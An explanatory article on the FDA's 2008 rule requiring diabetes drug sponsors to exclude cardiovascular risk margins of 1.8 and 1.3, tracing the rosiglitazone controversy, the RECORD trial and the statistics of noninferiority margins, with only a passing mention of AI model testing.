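# Drug safety rules that require a confidence bound to exclude a risk margin, and what they imply for AI developers

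## What the rule asks of a drug company

In the United States, a company cannot sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. The company developing the drug, called its sponsor, has to supply evidence that it is safe and that it works. Most of that evidence comes from randomized trials, which assign patients by chance to the new drug or to a comparator (a placebo or an existing treatment). These trials are usually decent at showing whether a drug works, but much worse at detecting a modest rise in the rate of a serious harm such as heart attacks. Few patients have a heart attack during a trial of ordinary length, and with only a handful of cases in each group, the trial cannot distinguish a harmless drug from one that raises the rate by 50%.

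Some drug safety rules require the sponsor to fill that gap in the evidence, though a regulator could instead leave the drug alone until someone shows that it does harm. The regulator sets a risk margin, the largest relative increase in risk that it will let a sponsor leave open, and the sponsor must show with a stated level of confidence that the true increase is smaller. A sponsor with too little data fails, even when nothing in the data points to harm.

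The best-known rule of this kind is the FDA's *Diabetes Mellitus* (2008), a guidance document for sponsors of new drugs for type 2 diabetes. The agency wrote it after a dispute over heart attacks among patients taking rosiglitazone, a diabetes drug already on the market. It recommended that sponsors rule out an 80% increase in cardiovascular risk before applying for approval and eventually a 30% increase. Sponsors had run several trials to satisfy it by the time the agency announced its withdrawal in the Federal Register (2020). AI developers now face a similar problem when they test a model for dangerous abilities before release, because the tests can be inconclusive and somebody has to decide what an inconclusive result means.

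### Hazard ratios and confidence intervals

Suppose 1,000 patients take a new drug for a year, another 1,000 take a comparator, and 20 patients in the comparator group have a heart attack. If 20 patients on the new drug also have one, the ratio of the two rates is 1.0. With 26 heart attacks on the drug the ratio is 1.3, and with 36 it is 1.8. Trials usually report this comparison as a hazard ratio (HR), which is the rate of events over time on the drug divided by the rate on the comparator. Using rates over time lets investigators include patients who join late or leave early for as long as the trial followed them. The 2008 guidance uses the looser term "risk ratio", but the two measures are nearly the same when events are this uncommon.

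A trial can observe a ratio of 1.0 by chance when the true ratio is higher or lower, so statisticians report a confidence interval, a range of true values that fit reasonably well with the data. The usual level is 95%. As Schumi and Wittes (2011) explain in *Through the looking glass*, a commentary for people who design trials, this means that if investigators repeated the trial endlessly and calculated the interval the same way each time, 95% of the intervals would contain the true effect. The top of the interval, called the upper confidence bound, is roughly the worst case consistent with the data. The diabetes rule's limits of 1.8 and 1.3 apply to this bound, not to the observed ratio.

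The confidence interval narrows as the number of events grows, so adding patients helps only if some of them have events. A trial of 10,000 healthy young volunteers in which no one had a heart attack would provide almost no information about the ratio.

### Two tests with opposite starting assumptions

A statistical test begins from a null hypothesis, a claim that stands until the data contradict it. In the ordinary test for harm the null hypothesis is that the drug does no harm, and the investigator needs strong data to overturn it. In symbols:

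- Null hypothesis: HR ≤ 1.0
- Harm shown if: the lower end of the 95% interval is above 1.0

With little data, the confidence interval is wide and its lower end falls below 1.0. The test then does not reject the null hypothesis, and no one acts because harm has not been shown.

The margin test turns this around. Write M for the risk margin:

- Null hypothesis: HR ≥ M
- Margin excluded if: the upper end of the 95% interval is below M

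The default assumption is that the drug raises risk by at least the margin M, and the sponsor needs strong data to reject it. With too little data, the confidence interval is wide, its upper end lies above M, and the sponsor fails to meet the rule.

Statisticians call a trial built on the second pattern a noninferiority trial, because it aims to show that a treatment is not worse than a comparator by more than a stated amount. The design is most familiar from tests of benefit. When it would be unethical to give patients a placebo, a sponsor can compare its drug with an established one and try to show that little of the established drug's effect is lost. The FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016) defines the null hypothesis for that case as inferiority by the margin or more, and compares the upper end of the confidence interval with the margin. Schumi and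 Wittes remark that the null hypothesis in a noninferiority trial "seems backwards." The FDA document expressly excludes safety, but the same logic applies there, with extra harm in place of lost benefit.

Three imaginary trials show the difference. Each splits its patients equally between drug and comparator and has an observed hazard ratio of exactly 1.0. They differ only in the number of events.

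| Events in the trial | 95% interval for the hazard ratio | Ordinary test shows harm? | Excludes 1.8? | Excludes 1.3? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.54 to 1.86 | No | No | No |
| 122 | 0.70 to 1.43 | No | Yes | No |
| 611 | 0.85 to 1.17 | No | Yes | Yes |

The ordinary test finds no significant increase in risk in any of the three trials, but that result doesn't show how large an increase could still be possible. The 611-event trial is compatible with an increase of at most about 17%. The 40-event trial is compatible with a drug that nearly doubles the risk and also with one that nearly halves it.

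The 40-event trial is also poor at detecting harm. With so few events, the ordinary test flags harm only if the observed ratio is above about 1.86. A drug that truly raised risk by half would reach that figure only about one time in four, so a sponsor that preferred not to find a problem would have reason to run small trials. A margin test reverses this incentive. With 40 events, the sponsor could exclude a ratio of 1.8 only by observing one below about 0.97, and 1.3 only by observing one below about 0.70. Even a sponsor with a harmless drug would be relying on luck unless it collected more events.

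The two tests limit different errors. The FDA's noninferiority guidance equates a two-sided 95% interval with a one-sided error rate of 2.5%. In the ordinary test, a drug with no effect on risk therefore has a 2.5% chance of wrongly looking harmful, a limit that protects the sponsor. In the margin test, a drug whose true ratio is exactly 1.8 has a 2.5% chance of wrongly passing, a limit that protects patients. Neither limit covers the opposite error, so a small ordinary test can miss real harm most of the time, and a small margin test can fail a safe drug most of the time.

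A sponsor that excludes the margin has not shown that its drug adds no risk. The 122-event trial excludes 1.8 but does not rule out a 43% increase. Schumi and Wittes point out that showing exact equality between two treatments would take an infinite sample, which is why every such trial needs a margin. The FDA's press release, available as Pharmaceutical Online's *FDA Announces New Recommendations On Evaluating Cardiovascular Risk In Drugs* (2008), described the rule as asking for evidence that a therapy "will not increase the risk" of events such as heart attacks. The guidance itself uses the more precise phrase "an unacceptable increase".

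### The December 2008 guidance, step by step

The FDA kept HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average blood sugar over the past two or three months, as an acceptable main measure of whether a diabetes drug works, because lowering it can reasonably be expected to reduce damage to small blood vessels. The agency added the cardiovascular requirement as a test of safety, so sponsors did not have to prove that their drugs prevent heart attacks. The requirement covered only type 2 diabetes. Patients with type 1 need insulin to stay alive, and the agency thought a long-term evaluation of heart risk might not be practical for them.

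Most of the instructions concern trials that sponsors have yet to run. Sponsors test doses and look for early signs of effect in phase 2 trials, with moderate numbers of patients, and get the main evidence for approval from phase 3 trials. The FDA asked each sponsor to set up an independent committee to adjudicate cardiovascular events in all phase 2 and phase 3 trials. The committee reviews each reported event and decides whether it really was, say, a heart attack, without knowing which treatment the patient received. According to the press release, the members should be outside cardiologists. The committee has to count cardiovascular deaths, heart attacks and strokes, and it may add hospital admissions for acute coronary syndrome (a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart), urgent procedures to reopen blocked arteries, and possibly other events.

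The agency also asked sponsors to enrol people at higher cardiovascular risk, including elderly patients and those with relatively advanced diabetes or some kidney impairment. These patients have more cardiovascular events, which provide the data for estimating risk. They are also likely to take the drug once it is on sale, so a trial in younger and healthier people would study the wrong population.

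Diabetes trials typically ran for three to six months, long enough to see blood sugar fall but too short to record many cardiovascular events. If 2% of patients have an event each year, a trial of 1,000 patients would produce only five to ten in that time, far too few to exclude the risk margin. The FDA expected that the controlled trials would have to run longer, and it gave two years as an example of a minimum. Longer trials would also provide some evidence about the risk of a drug that patients may take for the rest of their lives.

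Because one trial would seldom yield enough events, sponsors should plan from the start to combine the results of their phase 2 and phase 3 trials in a meta-analysis, under a protocol that names the endpoints and methods. The meta-analysis may include trials against placebo, trials against an active drug, and trials that add either the new drug or a placebo to standard therapy. It must preserve the randomized comparison within each study, so the analyst should compare drug and control patients within each trial before combining the results. If the sponsor instead merged all patients into one drug group and one control group, a trial in sick patients that put two people on the drug for every one on the comparator would make the drug look dangerous only because it added more sick patients to the drug group. The FDA also asked for the underlying data sets so that its reviewers could check the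 result.

Once the trials are complete, the sponsor compares the upper confidence bound with the two margins before it applies for approval.

**If the bound is 1.8 or higher,** the sponsor is not ready to apply and should run an additional large safety trial that, alone or together with the earlier trials, brings the bound below 1.8. The imaginary 40-event trial falls in this category even though its ratio is 1.0.

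**When the bound is between 1.3 and 1.8**, the FDA can approve the drug if the overall balance of risks and benefits supports approval, but the sponsor will generally have to run a trial after approval to bring the bound below 1.3. The sponsor can do this with a single large enough trial, or by combining a safety trial from before approval with a similarly designed one afterwards. The 122-event trial falls in this band. Doctors prescribe the drug during the post-approval trial, so patients take it while its risk is still uncertain.

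**Bound below 1.3.** If risks and benefits otherwise support approval, the sponsor generally needs no further cardiovascular trial. The 611-event trial gets this far.

The FDA told sponsors to consider the estimate and the whole confidence interval as well as the upper bound. It gave the example of an estimated risk ratio of 1.5, which would not be reassuring even with an upper bound under 1.8. A trial with 500 events and an observed ratio of 1.5 would have an interval of roughly 1.25 to 1.79. The trial would exclude the 1.8 margin, but it would also show harm by the ordinary test, because the whole interval lies above 1.0. Under the FDA's example, a sponsor could not treat the first finding as cancelling the second. Schumi and Wittes describe the equivalent result in a trial of benefit, where a new treatment is at once "non-inferior" and "inferior".

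### What gives the guidance its force

The guidance is formally nonbinding. FDA guidance documents describe the agency's current thinking, and the word "should" in them signals a recommendation. A sponsor may take another approach if it satisfies the statute and regulations. The FDA put the document into effect without first collecting comments because, according to the Federal Register's *Guidance for Industry on Diabetes Mellitus* (2008), sponsors with development programs already under way needed to know immediately.

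The law put pressure on drug companies to follow the guidance. Under the U.S. Code, the government must refuse an application if the tests do not show that the drug is safe, or if it has "insufficient information to determine whether such drug is safe". The statute sets no number for how much evidence is enough, but the guidance set one for a single kind of harm. A company that ignored the guidance would have had to persuade the same agency some other way.

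The FDA has less leverage once a drug is on the market. To withdraw an approval, the government has to give the company notice and a chance for a hearing, then make its own finding, for example that new evidence has undermined the earlier case for safety. If nobody runs a new trial, that evidence may never appear. The middle band of the diabetes rule would have been hard to enforce if the FDA had been unable to compel the trial it called for.

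Before the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act became law in September 2007, the FDA could require studies after approval in only three situations, according to its *Postmarketing Studies and Clinical Trials* (2011): accelerated approvals, postponed studies in children, and drugs approved on animal evidence because human efficacy trials were not possible. Other studies after approval generally depended on the company's agreement. The Act let the FDA require a trial to assess a known serious risk, to assess signals of one, or to identify an unexpected serious risk when the available data indicate the potential for it. The agency may draw on evidence about chemically or pharmacologically related drugs, which matters when a company's drug is new but belongs to an established class.

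The FDA can order a clinical trial only if it finds that a less demanding study, such as an analysis of medical records, would not be sufficient. To require a trial after approval, it must also have new safety information. The 2008 guidance cites the Act as authority for its required trial but doesn't explain which statutory purpose the trial would serve when the upper bound is, say, 1.43 around an estimate of 1.0. That result is hardly a signal of harm in the everyday sense, but the U.S. Code defines a signal broadly, as information about a serious adverse experience associated with a drug's use, and lists clinical trials among the sources of such information.

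Once the FDA requires a trial, the sponsor must submit a timetable and report on enrolment and any difficulties. A sponsor that breaks these requirements without good cause may not legally ship the drug across state lines. It also faces fines of up to $250,000 per violation, capped at $1 million in a single proceeding. If the violation continues for more than 30 days after the FDA gives notice, the fines double every 30 days, up to $1 million per period and $10 million in all.

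## Why the FDA wrote the rule

Before December 2008, a sponsor could get a diabetes drug approved by showing that it lowered blood sugar and had an acceptable safety record in its trials. The FDA was confident that lowering blood sugar would protect small blood vessels because, in large randomized trials published in 1993 and 1998, patients with lower blood sugar suffered less eye damage.

Heart attacks and strokes come from damage to larger vessels, and the evidence that lowering blood sugar protects those vessels was much weaker. *Effect of Rosiglitazone on the Risk of Myocardial Infarction* (Nissen and Wolski, 2007) reports that more than 65% of deaths in diabetic patients have cardiovascular causes, and calls the effect of lower blood sugar on large vessels unpredictable. A drug could therefore lower blood sugar as its label promised and still raise the risk of cardiovascular disease,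 the patient's most likely cause of death.

The trials that sponsors ran for approval were unlikely to reveal this. A background paper by the FDA (2018) describes the patients in some of the last programs designed before the rule. In the main trials of saxagliptin, between 3% and 13% of patients had a history of coronary artery disease. The sponsor of liraglutide excluded patients with significant cardiovascular disease, and the sponsor of alogliptin excluded those with a recent heart attack.

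### Three warnings

The first warning came from the University Group Diabetes Program (UGDP), which reported its results in 1970. Some of its patients followed a diet and took a fixed daily dose of tolbutamide, a pill that lowers blood sugar, for five to eight years. They died of cardiovascular causes at about two and a half times the rate of patients on diet alone. The difference in total deaths was not statistically significant, but the investigators stopped using the drug.

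In 2005 Steven Nissen, a cardiologist at the Cleveland Clinic, and his colleagues pooled five trials of muraglitazar, a drug then awaiting approval. Of the 2,374 patients on muraglitazar, 35 died or had a heart attack or stroke, compared with 9 of the 1,351 on placebo or pioglitazone, a related approved drug. The relative risk was 2.23, but with only 44 events the confidence interval was wide, from 1.07 (a 7% increase in risk) to 4.66 (more than a quadrupling). The FDA did not approve the drug, and its maker abandoned it.

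ACCORD, published in 2008, compared two targets for blood sugar, using whatever drugs were needed to reach them. One group aimed for an HbA1c of 6% or less and the other for 7% to 7.9%. Slightly fewer patients in the group with the lower target had a heart attack, stroke or cardiovascular death (352 against 371; hazard ratio 0.90, confidence interval 0.78 to 1.04). But more of them died of any cause (257 against 203; hazard ratio 1.22, confidence interval 1.01 to 1.46). Many of the patients took rosiglitazone, so the drug was suspected of contributing to the extra deaths. *The Blow Up*, a review of the rosiglitazone dispute, notes that later analyses of the trial could not confirm this.

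### How Nissen and Wolski found their 42 trials

The FDA approved rosiglitazone, sold by GlaxoSmithKline as Avandia, in 1999. European regulators first rejected the drug, then licensed it in 2000, and annual sales peaked at about $3.3 billion in 2006 (Wallach, Wang and colleagues, 2020, *Updating insights into rosiglitazone and cardiovascular risk through shared data*). That year GlaxoSmithKline gave regulators a combined analysis of its own trials, which suggested that the drug increased myocardial ischaemia, a shortage of blood to the heart muscle. The public learned of the problem in May 2007, when Nissen and his colleague Kathy Wolski published their meta-analysis.

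Nissen and Wolski had no access to patient records, so they worked from published papers, documents on the FDA's website and a registry of trial summaries that GlaxoSmithKline had opened under a legal settlement. The registry supplied 35 of the 42 trials in the final analysis, and 26 of those 35 had never appeared in a journal.

Nissen and Wolski screened 116 trials and kept those with a randomized comparison group, equal treatment time in every group, and more than 24 weeks on the drug. Of the 48 that qualified, they excluded six that had recorded no heart attacks or cardiovascular deaths. Two of the remaining 42 were large. DREAM tested whether rosiglitazone could prevent diabetes, and ADOPT compared it with older drugs as a first treatment.

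The trials included 27,843 patients in total but recorded only 158 heart attacks, 86 on rosiglitazone and 72 in the comparison groups. There were 61 cardiovascular deaths, 39 on rosiglitazone and 22 in the comparison groups. The paper reports odds ratios, which divide the odds of an event on the drug by the odds on the comparator. When events are this rare, an odds ratio is very close to a ratio of rates. The odds ratio was 1.43 for heart attacks (confidence interval 1.03 to 1.98) and 1.64 for cardiovascular death (0.98 to 2.74).

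The raw totals show a slightly lower rate of heart attacks on rosiglitazone, 0.55% of patients compared with 0.59% of the others. *The Blow Up* cites these figures as a sign that the headlines exaggerated the risk. The review is right that the absolute risk was small, but adding up the totals merges patients across trials, the error that the 2008 guidance later told sponsors to avoid. ADOPT ran longer than most of the other trials and assigned two patients to older drugs for every one on rosiglitazone, so it added a disproportionate number of heart attacks to the comparison group. The remaining 41 trials together had about three patients on rosiglitazone for every two on something else.

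### The arithmetic behind 1.43

Nissen and Wolski combined the trials with the Peto method, which suits rare events. For each trial the analyst works out how many heart attacks the rosiglitazone group would have had if the drug made no difference, and compares that with the number it actually had:

- Expected (E) = heart attacks in the whole trial × share of its patients on rosiglitazone
- Excess = observed (O) − expected (E)
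- Variance (V) ≈ heart attacks in the whole trial × share on rosiglitazone × share on comparator
- Logarithm of the pooled odds ratio = sum of all (O − E) ÷ sum of all V

Suppose a trial has 300 patients on rosiglitazone and 150 on a comparator, and the only heart attack is in the rosiglitazone group. The expected number for that group is two thirds, so the excess is one third, and V is about 0.22. In a trial with no heart attacks, the expected number, the excess and V are all zero, so the trial adds nothing to either sum.

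By the same formula, the published interval implies that the variances add up to about 36 and the excess to about 13 heart attacks. The rosiglitazone groups therefore had 86 heart attacks, where chance alone would have produced about 73. If three or four of those 86 had turned out to be something else, the lower end of the interval would have fallen below 1.0 and the result would no longer have been statistically significant. Nissen and Wolski acknowledged that small changes in how events were classified could shift their ratios, and that most of the trials had no committee to adjudicate the events.

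The method also assumes that every trial estimates one true odds ratio, the same for all patients, which makes it a fixed-effect method. A random-effects method lets the true ratio differ from trial to trial and usually gives a wider interval. Nissen and Wolski checked for differences between the trials, found no significant ones and kept the fixed-effect method. But such a check has little power when most trials have one or two events, and some of these trials had enrolled people with Alzheimer's disease or psoriasis rather than diabetes.

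### How other methods changed the answer

George Diamond and colleagues reanalyzed the data with six other methods, and *The Blow Up* recounts that none of them showed a significant increase in heart attacks. Diamond's group objected mainly to the fixed-effect model, the omission of trials without events and the mixing of different kinds of patients.

The most useful check is *Rosiglitazone* (Friedrich, Beyene and Adhikari, 2009), which reanalyzed the same registry, changing one decision at a time. It reported P-values, the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the drug had no effect. By convention, a result counts as significant when P is below 0.05.

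| Analysis | Heart attack | Cardiovascular death |
|---|---|---|
| Original: Peto method, 42 trials | Higher risk, P = 0.03 | Higher risk, P = 0.06 |
| Only groups whose other drugs were identical | Higher risk, P = 0.01 | Higher risk, P = 0.03 |
| Trials without events included, measured as a difference in risk | Higher risk, P = 0.06 | Higher risk, P = 0.16 |
| Standard odds-ratio methods that add half an event to empty groups | Not significant, most P-values 0.10 or more | Not significant, most P-values 0.10 or more |

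The second row makes the cleanest comparison, because some of the original trials compared rosiglitazone with another active drug. Rosiglitazone would look riskier than it is if that drug protects the heart, and safer if that drug harms it. Restricting the analysis to like-for-like groups raised the estimated risk.

The third row concerns absolute risk rather than the ratio between two groups. A trial in which nobody had a heart attack provides little information about that ratio, but it does show that the absolute risk was low. Even in the like-for-like groups, Friedrich and colleagues estimated the extra risk at 0.21 percentage points, or one additional heart attack for every 476 patients treated, with an interval from 244 to 10,000 patients.

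The methods in the fourth row deserve the least weight. They cannot handle a group with no events, so the analyst adds half an event to each group. In a trial with twice as many patients on the drug as on the comparator, half an event in each group makes the comparator's event rate look twice as high as the drug's. Many rosiglitazone trials had this imbalance, so the correction makes the drug look safer.

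Statistical significance could also depend on how events were counted. Another 2007 meta-analysis included only the four trials that had followed patients for at least a year, and it also found a significant increase in heart attacks (P = 0.02). When Friedrich and colleagues repeated it with the event definitions that Nissen and Wolski had used, P rose to 0.07.

Uneven follow-up was another source of bias, and no choice of formula could fix it. *Bayesian Random‐Effects Meta‐Analysis of Aggregate Data on Clinical Events* describes 54 rosiglitazone trials that went before the FDA in 2010. In two thirds of them, the dropout rate was higher in the comparison group than in the rosiglitazone group. Patients who drop out have less time in the trial during which a heart attack would be recorded. An odds ratio ignores that time, so some of the apparent harm may have come from the comparison groups'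 shorter follow-up.

### The trial that was already running

One trial, RECORD, had been designed to study rosiglitazone's effects on the heart. GlaxoSmithKline ran it because European regulators had asked for a long-term cardiovascular study when they licensed the drug. Its investigators enrolled 4,447 patients whose diabetes was poorly controlled on either metformin or a sulfonylurea, the two standard pills. They assigned 2,220 to add rosiglitazone and 2,227 to take metformin and a sulfonylurea together.

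RECORD was a noninferiority trial with a margin of 1.20. Its main endpoint was the first hospitalization or death from cardiovascular causes, a much broader category than heart attack. The trial was open-label, so patients and doctors knew which drug each patient was taking.

After the meta-analysis appeared, the investigators did an unplanned interim analysis of their data, at an average follow-up of 3.75 years. They found 217 main-endpoint events on rosiglitazone and 202 in the comparison group, a hazard ratio of 1.08 with a confidence interval from 0.89 to 1.31. The result did not show harm, but it also did not exclude an increase in risk as large as the trial's own margin. One reason was that only about 2.5% of patients had an event each year, when the planners had expected 11%.

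With these interim results added to the meta-analysis, the odds ratio for heart attack was 1.35 (1.04 to 1.75), still significant, and the odds ratio for cardiovascular death fell from 1.64 to 1.08.

### What the FDA took from it

By this time the dispute was also political, and Congress held hearings, partly over whether the company and the FDA should have disclosed earlier what they knew. According to *Thiazolidinediones*, a review of this class of drugs, an FDA advisory panel voted 20 to 3 in July 2007 that the evidence pointed to increased risk. The agency then gave the label a boxed warning, the most prominent kind, about myocardial ischaemia, but the drug stayed on the market.

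After rosiglitazone had been on sale for eight years, the existing trials still could not settle whether it caused heart attacks. The FDA could add a warning, but the confidence interval ran from a 3% increase in risk to a near doubling. A different but defensible statistical method could move its lower end below 1.0, which would make the data consistent with no added risk. The trials had enrolled thousands of patients but could neither clearly show harm nor rule it out.

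A second panel met in July 2008 to discuss diabetes drugs in general. It recommended longer trials in patients at higher cardiovascular risk, and a majority favoured an upper confidence bound between 1.2 and 1.4. Most of the instructions in the December guidance responded to problems with the rosiglitazone evidence. The guidance called for independent adjudication because so few of the rosiglitazone trials had used it, a meta-analysis protocol written in advance because analysts had argued afterwards about which method to use, and older and sicker patients because the original trials had recorded so few heart attacks. The FDA applied the rule to every new drug for type 2 diabetes, whether or not the drug had shown signs of trouble, which for rosiglitazone had appeared years after approval.

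### RECORD's final result and the objection to it

*Rosiglitazone evaluated for cardiovascular outcomes in oral agent combination therapy* (Home, Pocock and colleagues, 2009) reported the final result after an average of 5.5 years of follow-up. The main endpoint had occurred in 321 patients on rosiglitazone and 323 in the comparison group. The hazard ratio was 0.99, and its confidence interval (0.85 to 1.16) excluded the 1.20 margin.

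The result for heart attacks alone was much less informative. There were 64 heart attacks on rosiglitazone and 56 in the comparison group, a hazard ratio of 1.14 with an interval from 0.80 to 1.63. That interval includes both no effect and the 1.43 from Nissen and Wolski's meta-analysis, so RECORD did not contradict their finding. Home and colleagues called the heart attack data inconclusive, but they confirmed that rosiglitazone increased the risk of heart failure. Heart failure that led to hospital admission or death occurred in 61 patients on rosiglitazone and 29 in the comparison group, a hazard ratio of 2.10 (1.35 to 3.27).

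Critics focused on the open-label design. A doctor who knew that a patient was on rosiglitazone might send that patient to hospital more readily, or might report a doubtful case differently. Adjudication could only partly correct for this, because the committee judged only the cases that reached it. The low event rate also made people wonder whether the sites had missed events. The investigators replied that inspections in several countries had found no sign of biased reporting.

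The comparator drugs also made heart risk harder to judge. Metformin may protect the heart, and if it does, a drug that matches it is doing well. The older evidence on sulfonylureas and the heart was uncertain.

### Restrictions, then a reversal

An FDA panel reviewed rosiglitazone again in July 2010. Of its 33 members, 12 voted to take it off the market, 10 wanted much tighter control over prescriptions, 7 asked for further warnings, 3 wanted no change and 1 abstained. By then, Nissen and Wolski had updated their meta-analysis to 56 trials, and the odds ratio for heart attack had fallen to 1.28 (P = 0.04).

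European regulators suspended rosiglitazone that year. The FDA kept it on sale but restricted it, and American patients could eventually get it only from specialty mail-order pharmacies. The agency also stopped TIDE, a double-blind trial that was measuring the drug's cardiovascular outcomes and might have settled the question.

That left RECORD, and the FDA ordered GlaxoSmithKline to pay for a fresh review of it. *Results of a reevaluation of cardiovascular outcomes in the RECORD trial* (Mahaffey, Hafley and colleagues, 2013) describes the review, which the Duke Clinical Research Institute carried out. The Duke team searched the trial's database for every death and possible heart attack or stroke, went back to the clinics for more records, and had a new group of physicians adjudicate each case.

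The new results were close to the old ones. The hazard ratio for cardiovascular death, heart attack or stroke combined was 0.95 (0.78 to 1.17), compared with 0.93 (0.74 to 1.15) originally. For heart attack alone it was 1.13 (0.80 to 1.59). The two committees disagreed about the cause of death in 52 of the 251 cases that both judged, mostly because Duke's reviewers were more willing to call a poorly documented death unexplained.

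The review settled whether the original committee had mishandled the cases it saw, but it could do little more. Many clinics had disbanded their research teams, and the review added only 328 person-years of follow-up to the existing total of about 25,000. The reviewers judged the information insufficient for 35% of the events. They could not recover heart attacks that clinics had never reported, and Mahaffey and colleagues write that they had no way to remove biases from the open-label design. The review was also not fully independent, because members of RECORD's own steering committee helped write the paper.

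It was enough for the FDA to lift most of the restrictions in November 2013. Janet Woodcock, who ran the agency's drug center, said that "our level of concern is considerably reduced", as quoted in the American College of Cardiology's notice *FDA Relaxes Prescription, Use Restrictions for Avandia* (2013). The FDA ended the remaining safety program in December 2015, saying it was no longer necessary (FDA, 2015).

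The agency's stated reason, reprinted in *Rosiglitazone-containing Diabetes Medicines* (2013), was that recent data "do not show an increased risk of heart attack" compared with the two standard pills. This is the reasoning of the ordinary test for harm. Under a margin test, the heart attack result would have excluded 1.8 but not 1.3, because its upper bound was 1.59. On the combined endpoint that the 2008 guidance uses, though, the upper bound was 1.17, below both limits. Rosiglitazone, which had done much to prompt the rule, would therefore have passed it if the FDA had accepted an open-label trial with patchy records.

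### What is still unknown

GlaxoSmithKline later opened its patient-level data to outside researchers, and Wallach and colleagues used them to repeat the meta-analysis. They found 280 heart attacks in 33 trials with 21,156 patients. Nissen and Wolski had found 158 in a larger set of trials that only partly overlapped with this one. In most of the trials that earlier meta-analyses had also covered, the patient records included more heart attacks than the company's public summaries did.

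The odds ratio in these trials was 1.17 (0.92 to 1.51) for heart attack and 1.54 (1.14 to 2.09) for heart failure. Heart failure probably accounts for much of the team's main result, a 33% increase in a composite of heart attack, heart failure and death from any cause.

There is strong evidence that rosiglitazone raises the risk of heart failure. For heart attacks, every pooled estimate since 2007 has shown an increased risk, though the estimates have tended to shrink as the data grew. An increase of 10% or 20% would fit nearly all of the evidence. The original estimate of 43% now looks too high, although the patient-level trials alone do not rule it out. Nobody has shown convincingly that the drug raises cardiovascular deaths.

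When Wallach and colleagues added every other trial they could find except RECORD, they had 136 trials with almost 45,000 patients and 363 heart attacks. The odds ratio was 1.08, with an upper confidence bound of 1.31.

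## Choosing the risk margin

The FDA's 2008 guidance set its limits at 1.8 and 1.3 without explaining either number. Statisticians have a standard way to justify a noninferiority margin, but it works only in trials of benefit, where past data on an established drug limit how wide the margin can be.

### Margins in trials of benefit

When a company wants to show that its new drug prevents heart attacks nearly as well as an established one, the margin depends on two quantities, which the FDA labelled M1 and M2 in a 2010 draft guidance. M1 is the established drug's whole effect compared with placebo. M2 is the largest loss of that effect that doctors would accept in return for some other advantage, such as fewer side effects or simpler dosing.

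Schumi and Wittes describe a fixed-margin method, also known as 95-95 because it uses a 95% interval twice. With invented numbers, it works like this:

1. Pool the earlier trials of the established drug against placebo. Say patients on placebo had 1.50 times the event rate, with a 95% interval from 1.32 to 1.70.
2. Take the cautious end of that interval as M1, which makes M1 1.32.
3. Decide how much of the effect the new drug must keep. Keeping half means halving the logarithm of 1.32, which gives an M2 of about 1.15.
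4. Test the new drug against the established one and accept it if the upper confidence bound is below 1.15.

M1 is the upper limit on the margin. In this example, a company that asked for a margin of 1.5 would be asking to sell a drug that might be no better than placebo, and anyone could show this from the old trials.

The alternative, the synthesis method, combines the uncertainty in the old trials with the uncertainty in the new one. Without setting a fixed margin, it tests whether the new drug keeps the required share of the effect. The fixed-margin method is stricter because it assumes the worst about both sets of data at once. The imaginary 611-event trial described earlier, with an upper bound of 1.17, would fail the fixed margin of 1.15 but pass a synthesis test for keeping half the effect.

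Both methods rely on the established drug still working as well as it did in the old trials. They can also let losses add up over several generations of drugs. If a second drug loses half of the first drug's effect, and a third drug, tested only against the second, loses the same amount again, none of the effect may be left. Schumi and Wittes call this "biocreep".

Someone still has to judge how much of the effect a new drug must keep, and companies and regulators often disagree. Wangge, Putzeist and colleagues (2013), in *Regulatory Scientific Advice on Non-Inferiority Drug Trials*, read 156 confidential letters of advice that the European Medicines Agency (EMA) sent to companies in 2008 and 2009. The agency commented on the margin in 86 letters. It accepted the company's proposal in 42, asked for a stricter margin in 35 (about 40%) and questioned the justification in the other 9. The letters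 cover only effectiveness trials, and only companies that had asked for advice, so the rate of disagreement could differ among other sponsors.

Wangge and colleagues found that most guidelines available at the time offered only general advice on choosing a margin, including two from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which coordinates drug rules across countries. Regulators that did name a margin sometimes differed. For trials comparing how far two diabetes drugs lower HbA1c, a 2008 FDA draft suggested 0.3 or 0.4 percentage points, while the EMA's 2011 guideline suggested 0.3. The number of patients a trial needs is inversely proportional to the square of the margin, so a company using 0.3 needs almost 80% more patients than one using 0.4.

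### Why a safety margin has no M1

A diabetes drug's cardiovascular trial usually compares the drug with placebo, each added to standard care. Placebo does not prevent heart attacks, so there is no effect to preserve and no M1 to limit the margin. Past data therefore cannot show that a margin of 1.3 is acceptable and 1.5 is not.

Leening and Mahmoud (2021), in *Non-efficacy benefits and non-inferiority margins*, reviewed 59 recent noninferiority trials in cardiology. In six of them, regulators had required a company to show that a drug for another condition was safe for the heart compared with placebo. Leening and Mahmoud call this design "counterintuitive" because the comparison doesn't include the drug's benefit, which other studies have already shown.

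Schumi and Wittes mention the less formal approach of asking clinicians or patients how much they would give up for a treatment's other advantages. They doubt that this would satisfy a regulator in a trial of benefit, where the agency may want a justification from data. For safety, though, some version of that question is unavoidable, because the margin has to come from a judgement about how much extra harm is tolerable.

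### Where 1.8 and 1.3 came from

In July 2008, an FDA advisory panel voted 14 to 2 in favor of requiring long-term cardiovascular safety evidence for diabetes drugs that had shown no sign of cardiovascular trouble, according to Peck (2008), in *FDA Advisers Call for Cardiovascular-Safety Assessment of New Diabetes Drugs*. The FDA reworded the question during the meeting because several members wanted to let sponsors offer equivalent evidence, such as a planned combination of smaller trials, instead of a single large trial.

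The panel did not vote on a number. That afternoon John Jenkins, who directed the FDA's Office of New Drugs, told reporters that the committee "didn't specifically define what the unacceptable level of risk would be" (FDA, *Transcript for Media Availability*, 2008). According to the agency's 2018 background paper, a majority preferred an upper bound between 1.2 and 1.4. The two accounts are compatible if members discussed a range but voted only on the principle.

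Members also differed on timing. Peck reports that most wanted sponsors to finish the risk assessment before approval, although the panel made no clear recommendation. Jenkins heard many members support a rougher screen before approval, to rule out a large increase in risk, followed by a confirming study. The December guidance has this two-stage form.

The final limit of 1.3 is the midpoint of the panel's range, and 1.8 is well outside it. The guidance, the July briefing and the 2018 paper give no derivation for either number.

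Feasibility probably explains much of the gap between the 1.8 and 1.3 margins. At the briefing, Mary Parks, who ran the FDA division responsible for diabetes drugs, said that the agency already asked for at least 2,500 patients exposed to a new drug, about 1,500 of them for a year or more. If the other 1,000 took it for six months, then at 2 events per 100 patients a year, the drug group would have about 40 events, and an equally large comparison group would have about 40 more. With 80 events and an observed ratio of 1.0, the upper bound would be about 1.55, which excludes 1.8 but is far too high to exclude 1.3.

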